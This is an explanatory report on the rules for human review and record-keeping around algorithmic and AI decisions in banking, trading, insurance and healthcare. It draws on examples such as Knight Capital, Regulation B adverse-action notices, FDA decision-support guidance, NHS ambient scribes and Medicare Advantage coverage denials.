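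The main human safeguard in this tradition is independent challenge. SR 11-7 called it "effective challenge" and defined it as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. It depended on incentives, competence and influence. The FSB lists nearly the same requirements: incentive, ability and authority. The American guidance applied them to people who examine models, while the FSB applies them to anyone who oversees an AI system, including an employee who reviews single cases.

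Suppose a bank's developers finish a new credit model. A validator from another team checks whether its assumptions make sense, whether the people in the training data resemble current applicants, and whether its predictions match what borrowers later did. The validator might find that nearly all the data came from years of low unemployment, and refuse to approve the model until the developers test it under recession conditions. If the bank launches it anyway because the sales department has announced the launch date, the validator lacked influence and the challenge wasn't effective.

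The validator does not decide the woman's application. Reviewing a model and reviewing a decision catch different errors, and Better Markets' *Response to Consultation* describes an error that case-by-case review would probably miss. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the FSB about a student lender that paid $2.5 million in July 2025 to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general. The lender's AI underwriting model had used the default rates of applicants' colleges as an input, which penalised graduates of historically Black colleges and universities, even those with strong credit.

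An employee reviewing one of those files would have seen a low score and the applicant's college, but could not have told from the file that the model treated a whole group this way. A validator could have found the pattern in an afternoon by comparing results across colleges.

A model can predict defaults very well across 100,000 borrowers and still be wrong about one applicant who has a letter explaining a gap in her earnings. Validators cannot know about that letter, and they would be right to approve the model. A bank that cites its validation programme as evidence of human oversight has shown that somebody examined the model, but not that anybody considered her application.

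The 2026 guidance is important in American banking, but its reach is limited. It focuses on banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, although examiners can still act against a bank whose practices are unsafe or illegal. Better Markets pointed out that it also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators called "novel and rapidly evolving".

That exclusion could leave the guidance covering only part of a single loan decision. It covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores the applicant, but not a language model that reads her bank statements and drafts the refusal, although a mistake there could harm her just as much. Better Markets argued that existing frameworks cover the most consequential forms of AI least. Banks must still manage the risks of the excluded systems under their general duty to operate safely, but they and their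 examiners have no agreed text on what challenging such a system involves.

### Rules that give someone a job

Algorithmic trading has the most specific rules on human involvement in finance, even though no one could approve each order. In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found that, before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error. People were in a position to watch the system, but the firm hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody had the job of acting on them. Staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

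The EU's detailed rules on algorithmic trading, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, assign people to particular moments:

- Before a firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm, a person whom senior management has designated must authorise it.
- While the algorithm trades, the trader in charge of it and a separate risk control function must both monitor it in real time. The system must produce alerts within five seconds of the relevant event.
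- After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- If an automatic limit blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, the risk management function must verify the order and a designated individual must authorise it.

Firms must also have a kill switch, as in the FSB's list, so that they can cancel all their unexecuted orders at once in an emergency.

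Under the rule on blocked orders, software blocks traders' orders and a person must approve any exception. This reverses the loan case, where a person is supposed to restrain the software. The rule is also one of the few in finance that require a named person to approve an individual transaction. It works because exceptions are rare. Someone who authorised thousands of blocked orders a day would soon be approving them without scrutiny, like the employee who presses "confirm".

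American rules rely more on certification by senior executives. Under the SEC's market access rule, brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that prevent orders above preset credit limits and orders that appear erroneous. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million in 2013 in its first case under this rule.

European insurance guidance is much less specific. In August 2025 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion on AI governance and risk management for the national authorities that supervise insurers. It covers AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, such as a model that prices car insurance or sorts household claims. It explains how existing insurance law applies to AI and adds no new requirements.

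EIOPA expects human oversight throughout a system's life, in proportion to its risk and impact. It holds the board responsible for the overall use of AI, and expects compliance, audit and actuarial staff to cover their own areas and employees to receive training suited to their roles. It does not ask for a person to approve each price or claim. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, an insurer that sells both life and car policies will therefore need a life insurance pricing model designed for human oversight under Article 14, but can decide for itself how closely people should supervise its car insurance model.

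The UK emphasises who is accountable for the result. The FCA reaffirmed in June 2026 that it does not plan AI-specific rules, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*. The FCA relies on existing frameworks such as the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Its examples of good and poor practice are meant to help firms apply the existing framework to AI, as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) notes.

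Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager personally, but it has to prove that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. A wrong refusal by the loan model wouldn't be enough on its own. The case would be much stronger if the head of lending had received three reports that the model was rejecting people with gaps in their earnings and had left it running.

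The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects banks that use internal models to calculate their capital requirements to make a senior manager responsible for the whole model risk framework. It set this out in its 2023 supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23. Like the American guidance, the statement covers models rather than individual decisions, but it goes further by giving responsibility to a person the regulator can take action against.

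More autonomous AI makes "reasonable steps" harder to define. In 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review, a report on AI in retail finance. According to the law firm TLT, the review describes an "autonomy spectrum" along which people gradually move from doing tasks themselves to setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing the results. Where AI acts largely on its own, a manager would have to defend a decision with evidence of the limits they set and how quickly somebody noticed when the system exceeded them, rather than by showing that competent staff made it. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the regime will remain unchanged, but the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how it applies to autonomous AI.

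### How much already runs without a person

In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024, UK financial firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some degree of automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

The 2% figure is easy to misuse. It is two years old, and financial firms have since begun to adopt AI agents. More importantly, it counts uses, not decisions. A bank with fifty AI systems, one of which decides every credit card application by itself, would report that 2% of its uses were fully autonomous. The other forty-nine might draft emails and summarise meetings, while that one system could make nearly all the bank's decisions about who gets credit.

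Figures for particular activities are far higher. Better Markets describes a lending platform that makes over 90% of its loans without human intervention, and cites an estimate that algorithms account for 60–70% of trades. Better Markets is an advocacy group, and one highly automated lender doesn't represent the market. The FSB found in its June draft that banks were still cautious about using AI for core financial decisions in customer-facing work, partly because the results are hard to explain. Both accounts can be true because old banks, unlike specialist online lenders, usually haven't built their businesses around automation.

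Neither the official percentages nor these examples include the number of people who were refused by software and never had a human look at their case. Anyone who wants to know whether oversight protects customers would need to collect that number.

### Flexibility or a right to review

The industry wants regulators to leave the choice of oversight to firms. In its response to the June consultation, the Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other capital markets firms, asked the FSB to keep its approach "principles-based, proportionate, and technology-neutral" (GFMA, 2026). It did not want the sound practices or case studies to become prescriptive requirements. UK Finance (2026), responding for British banks and other financial firms, broadly supported the FSB and proposed no additional requirements.

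There are good reasons for this position. A fraud model has to stop a suspicious card payment before the money leaves, so human review an hour later would be too late. Requiring approval for every decision would also use up reviewers' time on easy cases. GFMA welcomed the FSB's acknowledgement that avoiding AI has downsides too. For example, a bank that gives up automated monitoring may miss fraud that a competitor's system would have caught.

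Better Markets is less worried about a rigid rule than about a voluntary menu that could become "a document that validates whatever an institution was already doing". It disagrees with the FSB most sharply on proportionality. The FSB lets both the institution's size and the risk of the use affect how much oversight is appropriate, while Better Markets wants the risk of the use to set the minimum, whatever the institution's size. Better Markets seems right about consumer lending, because a refusal does the same damage to an applicant whether it comes from a global bank or a lender with thirty employees. A small lender that can't afford to supervise a complex model can use a simpler one.

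Better Markets also asked for a named senior person to be accountable for each high-risk use, even when a vendor built the system or nobody can explain a particular result. It proposed a strong presumption against full autonomy where AI agents handle customers' money or make legally consequential decisions about consumers. Firms could still automate these tasks fully, but they would have to justify removing people from the process.

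Finance Watch, a Brussels-based public interest group, argues in its *Response to Consultation* that voluntary practices are insufficient and that the FSB's members should adopt regulatory standards and write them into law. It also says that "black box" models make human intervention "impractical, if not impossible", because people can't analyse how the models produce their outputs.

A right to human review can be useful even when a score is opaque, because a reviewer doesn't always need to understand the score to reach a better decision. A loan employee can put the score aside, read the applicant's bank statements and letter about a gap in earnings, and assess the application afresh. An opaque system is a bigger problem when the reviewer has no independent evidence, as with a fraud alert based on thousands of other customers' transactions.

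The consultation is a poor guide to how much support each side has. The FSB (2026) lists more than 120 respondents, most of them financial firms, trade associations, technology vendors and consultants. Only a few are consumer or public interest groups.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. Borrowers can get a clear explanation of the assessment, give the lender their view, and request a review of the assessment and the decision. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

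The word "involves" makes this right broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. A borrower has the right if software processed her data as part of the assessment. She doesn't have to prove that the employee who confirmed the decision did so without really reviewing it, or that the lender drew strongly on a credit bureau's score, as in the SCHUFA ruling.

The directive still lets the lender automate the first decision and requires a person to review it only if the borrower asks. This answers much of the industry's objection, because speed matters far less after a refusal than before a card payment goes through. Like the UK's regime, the directive does not help borrowers who never ask. Applicants refused by an American bank are in a still weaker position, because federal credit law entitles them to the specific reasons for the refusal but gives them no general right to have a person reconsider it.

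## What must financial firms record?

An American bank that refuses someone a loan must keep the documents behind its reasons. Such record-keeping duties are much older than AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, adopted its record rules for brokers in 1935. Such rules cover orders, letters, memos and loan applications, so firms now have to work out whether a prompt, a score or a click on "confirm" counts as any of these.

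### What American brokers must keep

SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records that a broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself, must create. Rule 17a-4 sets how long the firm must keep those records and certain other documents it produces. A duty to keep a human reviewer's notes therefore doesn't require the reviewer to write any.

When a customer orders shares, Rule 17a-3 requires a memorandum of the order. The memorandum must show the terms, the account, when the firm received and entered the order, the execution price, the employee responsible for the account and, in most cases, anyone else who entered or accepted the order. It does not have to identify an AI model that suggested the purchase.

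The text of Rule 17a-4 in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* sets these minimum periods, among others:

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Daily trade records and ledgers | 6 years |
| Order memoranda | 3 years |
| Business communications, and any approvals of them | 3 years |
| Compliance and supervision manuals | 3 years after the firm stops using them |
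| Reports that review customer accounts for unusual activity | 18 months |

The word "approvals" means that if a language model drafts an email to a customer and a supervisor approves it, the firm must keep both the email and the approval. It doesn't have to record what the supervisor checked. Similarly, a broker must keep the information it collected from a retail customer and gave to her, but when the SEC tightened its rules on investment recommendations in 2019, it chose not to require a written basis for each one.

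Rule 17a-4 also governs how brokers store electronic records. They once had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). In 2022 the SEC kept that option and added an alternative, a time-stamped audit trail. The trail must preserve every modification and deletion, the time of each, and the identity of the person responsible, if any, so that the firm can re-create the original record.

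If an employee writes "income not verified" in a file at 14:02 and changes it to "income too low" at 16:30, a WORM system stores the new version separately and leaves the first unchanged. An audit-trail system can overwrite the text, as ordinary business software does, provided it keeps the old wording and logs who changed it and when. "Audit trail" here means the history of one record, which is narrower than a chain linking the model, the reviewer and the decision. If the record contains only a reviewer's click, either method would preserve it but provide no further evidence.

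### Is a prompt a record?

A firm is responsible for what it sends to customers, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Internal use is harder to classify. An employee might question a chatbot, copy two paragraphs into a report and close the window. Rule 17a-4 covers communications relating to the firm's "business as such". In July, Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) noted that neither the SEC nor FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, had stated whether a prompt or its output counts as such a communication.

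In *AI Prompts and Responses*, Diamond and Sheridan imagine a compliance officer who drafts a supervisory procedure with a personal ChatGPT account and keeps no record of the exchange. The procedure turns out to lack key elements, and FINRA asks who wrote it. The officer could argue that communication takes place between people, so a prompt is more like a database search or a spreadsheet command. The officer could also argue that drafting compliance policy isn't the firm's business "as such", which is trading securities.

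On the other side, Diamond and Sheridan argue that prompts go to a company whose employees may see them, and that the exchange works like an internal memo. They add that the exchange would show an examiner how much care went into the procedure.

The argument about the AI company's employees is too broad, because it would make any draft saved with a cloud provider a communication. The memo comparison is stronger. A request to shorten a paragraph is a command to a machine, but if the officer asked which trades need review, received five suggestions and dropped one, the transcript may be the only record of why the procedure leaves that one out. The "as such" argument also became weaker in February 2026, when a federal court rejected a similar argument from the brokerage Arete about text messages, some of which concerned compliance.

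Diamond and Sheridan think the SEC's current leadership is unlikely to seek large penalties over prompts, but they still advise cautious firms to restrict staff to approved tools that save prompts and outputs. That seems sensible because, if a prompt written this month is a record, the firm must still have it in December 2029, when different people may be running the SEC. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, wants the SEC to narrow the range of electronic communications that firms must keep and to apply a uniform three-year retention period.

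FINRA has described what a useful log would contain, though it hasn't settled the legal question. Its existing rules on supervision, communications and recordkeeping apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. FINRA's *GenAI*, the online version of a new section in its 2026 oversight report, describes monitoring prompts, responses and outputs as something firms "may want to consider". This may include storing prompt and output logs, tracking which model version the firm used and when, and having people review outputs, with regular checks for errors and bias.

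Version tracking matters because a vendor can update a model without changing its name, and the same prompt may then produce a different answer. Even an unchanged language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a firm that saves only the prompts may be unable to recover what its employee read.

FINRA is stricter about reviews of suspicious trading. Its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) lists "Not documenting alert review findings" among the failings in firms' surveillance. A firm that uses a language model to sort these alerts would be wise to assume that the stricter expectation applies, because its employees are still reviewing alerts. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's new report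 for 2027 adds detailed activity logs for AI agents to its suggestions.

### Tracing a reason back to the data

Lenders have firmer rules. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives an American lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses must either state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

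*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary on the regulation, requires a lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can name a factor without explaining its effect, so "length of residence" is enough. It can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't understand how that factor relates to creditworthiness. If the real reason is missing from a standard form, the lender can't tick the nearest one instead.

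To choose the reasons, the lender needs to know what lowered this applicant's score. The commentary accepts several methods. One compares her points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose the woman with the score of 512 had applied to an American bank with a pass mark of 575 and a simple model that adds up points:

| Factor | Her points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
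|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 60 | 115 | 55 |
| Share of card limit in use | 120 | 140 | 20 |
| Time at current address | 152 | 155 | 3 |
| Repayment history | 180 | 170 | None |
| Total | 512 | 580 | 68 |

The bank would cite her time in her current job and her card use as the reasons. To defend those reasons a year later, it would need her data, the version of the model that scored her and the averages in the third column.

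Many machine-learning models don't score applicants by adding up points, so the lender has to estimate how much each input contributed. A common method, Shapley values, considers the inputs in every possible order and averages how much adding each one changes the score. The result depends on the baseline, which is the typical applicant used for comparison. If the lender changes the baseline, "time in current job" might drop from the largest contributor to the third largest, even though the model and the applicant's data are the same. The lender should therefore record the baseline and the method as well.

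The audit trail also has to link the model's inputs to the documents they came from. If software misread a bank statement and recorded a steady salary as irregular, "irregular income" would correctly describe what the model scored but would be false about the applicant. A reviewer could find the error only by comparing the input with the original statement.

CFPB's *Record retention* requires lenders to keep the application, any other recorded information they used to evaluate it, the notice and the stated reasons. They must keep these records for 25 months after the notice for consumer credit and generally 12 months for business credit. A lender that knows it is under investigation, or has received notice of a lawsuit under the Act, must keep them until the matter ends. But applicants generally have five years to sue, so a lender unaware of any investigation or lawsuit can destroy a consumer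 credit file almost three years before the applicant's time to sue runs out.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* makes a further exception for automated decisions. A lender that decides mechanically, using only items it has entered into a computer from a written application, can keep just the data it entered and not the whole form. Suppose an applicant wrote that she had been in her job for 61 months and an employee typed 16. The surviving record would show 16, the stated reason for the decision would match it, and the lender could lawfully have discarded the evidence of the mistake. The exception probably made sense when paper was expensive to store, but it is hard to justify for a scanned form.

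The CFPB issued two circulars that applied the notice rules to AI. In 2022, it said lenders couldn't use complex algorithms that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023, it warned them not to rely on the checklist in the sample forms when it didn't contain the true reasons. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau's caveat that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final".

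The practical effect on notices is limited, because the circulars interpreted a regulation and an official commentary that remain in force. A lender whose model is hard to explain still can't send false or vague reasons. The CFPB amended Regulation B itself in April 2026, but none of the three principal changes described in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) concerns notices or retention. The most important change removed the provisions supporting liability for practices that are neutral on their face but harm a protected group more than others.

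### Trading records in the EU

EU law requires much more detail about an order for shares than US law does about a refused loan. Under EU algorithmic trading rules, a firm that uses high-frequency techniques must keep a time-sequenced record of every order, including cancellations, and of every execution and quotation. The record covers the instrument, price, quantity, time and any later changes to the order. It also identifies the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and for the execution. The firm must keep these records for five years from the day it submits the order. Other investment firms must also keep the relevant data on their orders and transactions for five years.

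Firms must also record when each material change to an algorithmic trading system was made, who made it, who approved it and what it altered. Every year the risk management function writes a validation report on the firm's algorithms and controls, internal audit examines it, and senior management approves it.

An investigator looking into a burst of strange orders on a Tuesday could therefore identify the algorithm from the order records, find that someone changed it on Monday evening, and ask the person who approved the change what testing they had seen. These records come close to a full audit trail from a decision to the people responsible for the system.

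The audit trail is weaker when a person and an algorithm share a decision. EU transaction reporting rules require firms to give one identifier for the person or algorithm that executed a trade. If both were involved, the firm names whichever was primarily responsible, according to criteria it set in advance. When a trader accepts an algorithm's suggestion, the record might therefore name only the trader or only the algorithm. It has no field for the trader's reasons.

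### Records about the model

Banks also keep documents about each model. A model inventory lists the models in use, typically with their purpose, owner and validation status. A validation report shows who tested a model, on what data and with what result, and a change record shows what the developers altered afterwards.

In the US, these documents are based mostly on the non-binding model risk guidance of April 2026. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance covers model development, validation, monitoring, governance and vendor products. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, so a simple rule that rejects every applicant under 18 doesn't count. The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use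 of AI, including the generative and agentic systems that the guidance excludes.

Singapore's draft guidelines called for an inventory of AI systems in general, which would include the language models that the American guidance omits. The FSB's June draft covered documentation under organisation-wide governance, alongside the risk management framework, and covered human oversight separately under the management of each system. A firm could therefore follow the documentation chapter closely and keep excellent records of its models without keeping good records of its reviewers.

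The model file and the loan file are much more useful when a version number connects them. Suppose the bank validated version 4.1 of its credit model in March and switched to version 4.3 in June, and the woman's file lists only "credit model". The bank can produce a validation report but can't show that it covers the version that scored her. EU trading firms have to identify the algorithm in each order record, but Regulation B has no equivalent requirement for loans.

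### One refused loan

Suppose the American bank handled the woman's application just as the British one did, and also bought a credit report on her. The SEC's broker rules don't apply to the loan, but several others might:

| Rule | What it compels | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The application or entered data, other recorded information used in the evaluation, the notice, the specific reasons, any written complaint from her alleging a violation | Model version, method for choosing the reasons, the employee's identity |
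| Fair Credit Reporting Act | A notice with the credit score used, its date, its supplier, the main factors that lowered it and the credit bureau's contact details | The bank's own reasons for refusing |
| US model risk guidance (not binding) | Nothing about her application | Everything about her application |
| EU AI Act, if the bank were in Dublin | An automatic event log, kept for at least six months with the bank's other regulatory records | Who confirmed the refusal and why |

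The contents of the credit-report notice come partly from a Federal Reserve document on the Act. Under the CFPB's commentary, they can't replace the reasons required by Regulation B, because factors that lowered an applicant's credit score aren't necessarily the reasons the bank turned her down.

None of these rules requires the employee to write down what they read or why they agreed with the model. But if the employee writes a note and uses it in evaluating the application, Regulation B requires the bank to keep it. A bank worried about lawsuits may therefore prefer that employees not write down their doubts, because a note such as "score looks wrong, she has a letter about the gap in her earnings, but no time to check" would be valuable evidence for the woman's lawyer.

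But the bank can't write an accurate notice without knowing what the employee did. Under the CFPB commentary, the reasons it gives depend on the stage at which the application was refused. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the application passed the scoring stage and a person then refused it, they must come from what that person reviewed. If the score fell into a "gray band" that neither approved nor refused the application, and a person then refused it, they must come from both.

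At 14:02 the employee either accepted the score without looking further or read the bank statements and formed a view. The click looks the same in both cases, though the correct reasons for the refusal may differ. If software fills in the letter from the model's factors, the letter will give the correct reasons when the employee simply accepted the score. It may omit the actual reason if the employee refused the applicant because of an unpaid debt in the statements.

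Financial regulators sometimes require firms to record a reviewer's reasons. The EU's market abuse rules require firms that arrange or execute trades to ensure an appropriate level of human analysis when they monitor for insider dealing and manipulation. Firms must keep the analysis of each suspicious case they examine, including their reasons for reporting it or not, for five years. An analyst who dismisses a software alert therefore has to record why.

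In the United States, by contrast, the Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, and the banking regulators stated in October 2025 that a bank doesn't have to document a decision not to file a report on suspected money laundering. This saves a lot of work because most alerts turn out to be harmless, and an analyst with a hundred to close may paste the same sentence into every file anyway. But without written reasons, an examiner who finds a missed case can't tell whether the analyst misjudged the evidence or never looked at it.

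## When must a clinician review an AI output?

American health insurers often need a clinician to make the decision to refuse to cover treatment, whereas American lenders can usually let software refuse a loan. The rules on diagnosis are looser, and no general US law requires a doctor to check what software recommends. Regulators decide how closely to regulate the software based on whether the doctor could check its recommendation. In England, clinicians who use AI to draft a clinical note must check it before it enters the patient's record.

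### Can the doctor check the recommendation?

Suppose a hospital doctor enters a patient's symptoms, recent admissions and previous antibiotics into a program, which recommends one antibiotic. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much of the software that helps with diagnosis and treatment. But the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. If the antibiotic program qualifies for this exclusion, its maker can sell it without showing the FDA that it works.

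The software must meet all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

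FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, recommends ways to meet the last criterion, the independent-review test. The maker should explain in plain language who should use the software and for which patients, what data it needs, and how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. For example, the antibiotic program might warn that a kidney test is missing, and the doctor could then order one before prescribing.

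The program can pass the FDA's test even if no doctor ever reviews its recommendations, because the test concerns what the maker intends the software to let doctors do. The test doesn't stop a doctor from accepting every suggestion unread, and the FDA doesn't generally regulate how doctors practise. But that doctor may be liable for malpractice if a patient is harmed.

The FDA's guidance says automation bias can lead doctors to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. The agency thinks urgency makes both errors more likely, so it regulates software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a medical device. It is lenient towards a program that predicts future heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate the same program as a device if it predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours.

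The 2026 guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version about software that offers only one recommendation. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* explains that the older text treated software as a device if it gave a single, specific answer instead of a list of options. The antibiotic program would have needed to list alternatives, even if none were clinically appropriate. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

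The change makes rubber-stamping slightly easier, because a doctor shown a single suggestion can just click "accept" instead of having to choose from a list of five drugs. A list padded with bad options wouldn't have been much of a safeguard, though. The change also leaves software makers somewhat exposed to enforcement, because the FDA has only promised not to enforce the rules, in guidance that isn't binding, and could change its mind without a new statute.

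Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the agency mostly moved its limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, and still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A decision is presumably time-critical if a sepsis warning gives the doctor ten minutes to act, but if it gives six hours, the case is harder to classify and the software's maker has to guess or ask the agency.

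The exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals, so software that advises patients or their carers does not qualify. EU law has no equivalent exemption for software that a doctor can check, so the AI Act's oversight duties will apply to most such software from August 2028.

### Results that no clinician has to read

Software that fails the independent-review test can still be legal. Its maker may have to give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective, and the agency can authorise it to work without a clinician's interpretation. In April 2018 the FDA did so for IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which detects diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports either that the patient needs to see an eye specialist or that they should be tested again in 12 months.

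The FDA based its decision on a study of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild retinopathy and 89.5% of those without it. If 1,000 patients took the test and 200 had more than mild retinopathy, the software would miss about 25 of them and refer about 84 others unnecessarily. The specialist would discover the unnecessary referrals, but the missed cases would probably go undetected until the next test unless the patients noticed symptoms.

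People still decide which patients take the test. The FDA authorised the software for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and advised against using it for people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters. A clinic that ignores these limits is using the software on patients for whom nobody has measured its accuracy.

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, obtained European certification in 2022 to report on chest X-rays in which it finds no abnormality. It leaves the rest to radiologists. This saves them from reading many normal images, but they don't see an X-ray that the software wrongly classifies as normal unless it is in a sample the hospital has them check.

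The autonomous eye test had to meet a higher standard of evidence than the antibiotic program would. The FDA knows roughly how often the eye test is wrong when used without a doctor. The law assumes that doctors can correct the antibiotic program's errors, so its maker doesn't have to tell the agency how often those errors occur or how often doctors correct them.

### Notes written by software

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note or a letter. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises organisations adopting these tools. Its current version, the second, links the advice to a national registry of suppliers and adds points about running pilots and integrating scribes with other systems.

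Further guidance in April 2026 covered privacy and the use of patients' information, with separate sections for patients, health professionals and information governance staff, according to Mills & Reeve's *NHS England sets out the rules for safe use* (2026). Clinicians keep full responsibility for the accuracy of their records and must check and correct an ambient scribe's output before adding it to a patient's record, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

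This is human-in-the-loop review, and it has a better chance of working than most because the doctor has just heard the conversation that the scribe summarised, whereas an employee reviewing a loan application sees only documents about the applicant. If a patient said that she stopped taking her blood pressure tablets in March and the draft lists them as current, the doctor has good evidence that the draft is wrong.

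Doctors check an AI scribe's draft against their memory of the consultation, and that memory fades. A doctor who reads the draft before the next patient comes in will probably notice a mistake about the patient's tablets, while one who signs twenty drafts at the end of the day may not remember which patient it was. Omissions are harder to spot than false statements because nothing on the page looks wrong. If the scribe leaves out a patient's remark that her father died of a heart attack at 45, the doctor will notice only if they remember her saying it.

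If an AI scribe translates from a language the doctor doesn't speak, the doctor can't compare the draft with what the patient said. NHS England recommends additional validation in such cases. A bilingual colleague or interpreter could provide it, but the doctor couldn't do so by rereading the draft.

Checking the scribe's output takes some of the time the scribe is meant to save. If a scribe saves three minutes per patient and the clinic uses all three for extra appointments, the doctor has no time left for checking. The manager who sets the timetable therefore strongly influences whether doctors follow the guidance.

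NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* also tells clinicians to check, before the consultation starts, whether their organisation has approved the scribing product and what rules apply to its use. A doctor who records patients with an app on a personal phone may break those rules even if the notes are accurate.

Sinclair McAusland explains in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare* that the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, treats AI transcribers as medical devices if they produce summaries for a medical purpose. A summary can omit details, such as a remark about the patient's father, before the doctor has judged whether they matter. A plain transcript leaves that judgement to the doctor.

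### Refusing to pay for treatment

The clearest requirement for clinician review is in American health insurance. Many people on Medicare, the federal programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, receive their benefits through private plans called Medicare Advantage. If such a plan expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary, federal regulations require a physician or another professional with suitable expertise to review the decision before the plan issues it.

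The regulations also require the plan to consider the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), explained how this applies to AI. Plans may use an algorithm to help make a coverage decision, but an algorithm that bases the decision on a larger data set instead of the individual's circumstances doesn't comply. CMS gave the example of software that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plan can't end the care based on that prediction alone.

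A prediction may be accurate overall and still not fit a particular patient. Suppose 80% of patients with a similar fracture go home within 17 days. A patient who still can't climb her stairs on day 17 may be among the other 20%, and only her notes or an examination can show this.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that the state regulates. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional can decide whether care is medically necessary, and the insurer's or plan's software must not "deny, delay, or modify" care on those grounds. The software must also take into account the patient's own clinical circumstances and can't rely solely on group data. Other states have since passed similar laws.

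| Rule | Where it applies | Requirement for a refusal on medical grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage regulations | Private Medicare plans | A professional with suitable expertise reviews it before the plan issues it |
| California SB 1120 | Health plans and insurers under state regulation | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional decides |
| Texas SB 815, from September 2025 | Companies that review whether care is necessary | No automated system may make the decision "wholly or partly" |
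| Arizona HB 2175, from July 2026 | Health insurers | A medical director reviews it individually, using independent medical judgement |
| WISeR model, from January 2026 | Traditional Medicare, for selected services in six states | A licensed clinician decides |

The Texas law looks the strictest, because a physician who reads a low score and refuses treatment might be letting the software make part of the decision. Insurers will presumably argue that the software only informed the physician. Arizona's wording seems more useful against rubber-stamping, because it forbids the medical director from relying solely on someone else's recommendation, so an investigator can ask what else the director considered.

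All these laws leave insurers free to automate approvals. This makes sense for protecting patients, who are rarely harmed when an insurer pays for too much. It also lets insurers use their reviewers' time on cases where review might help.

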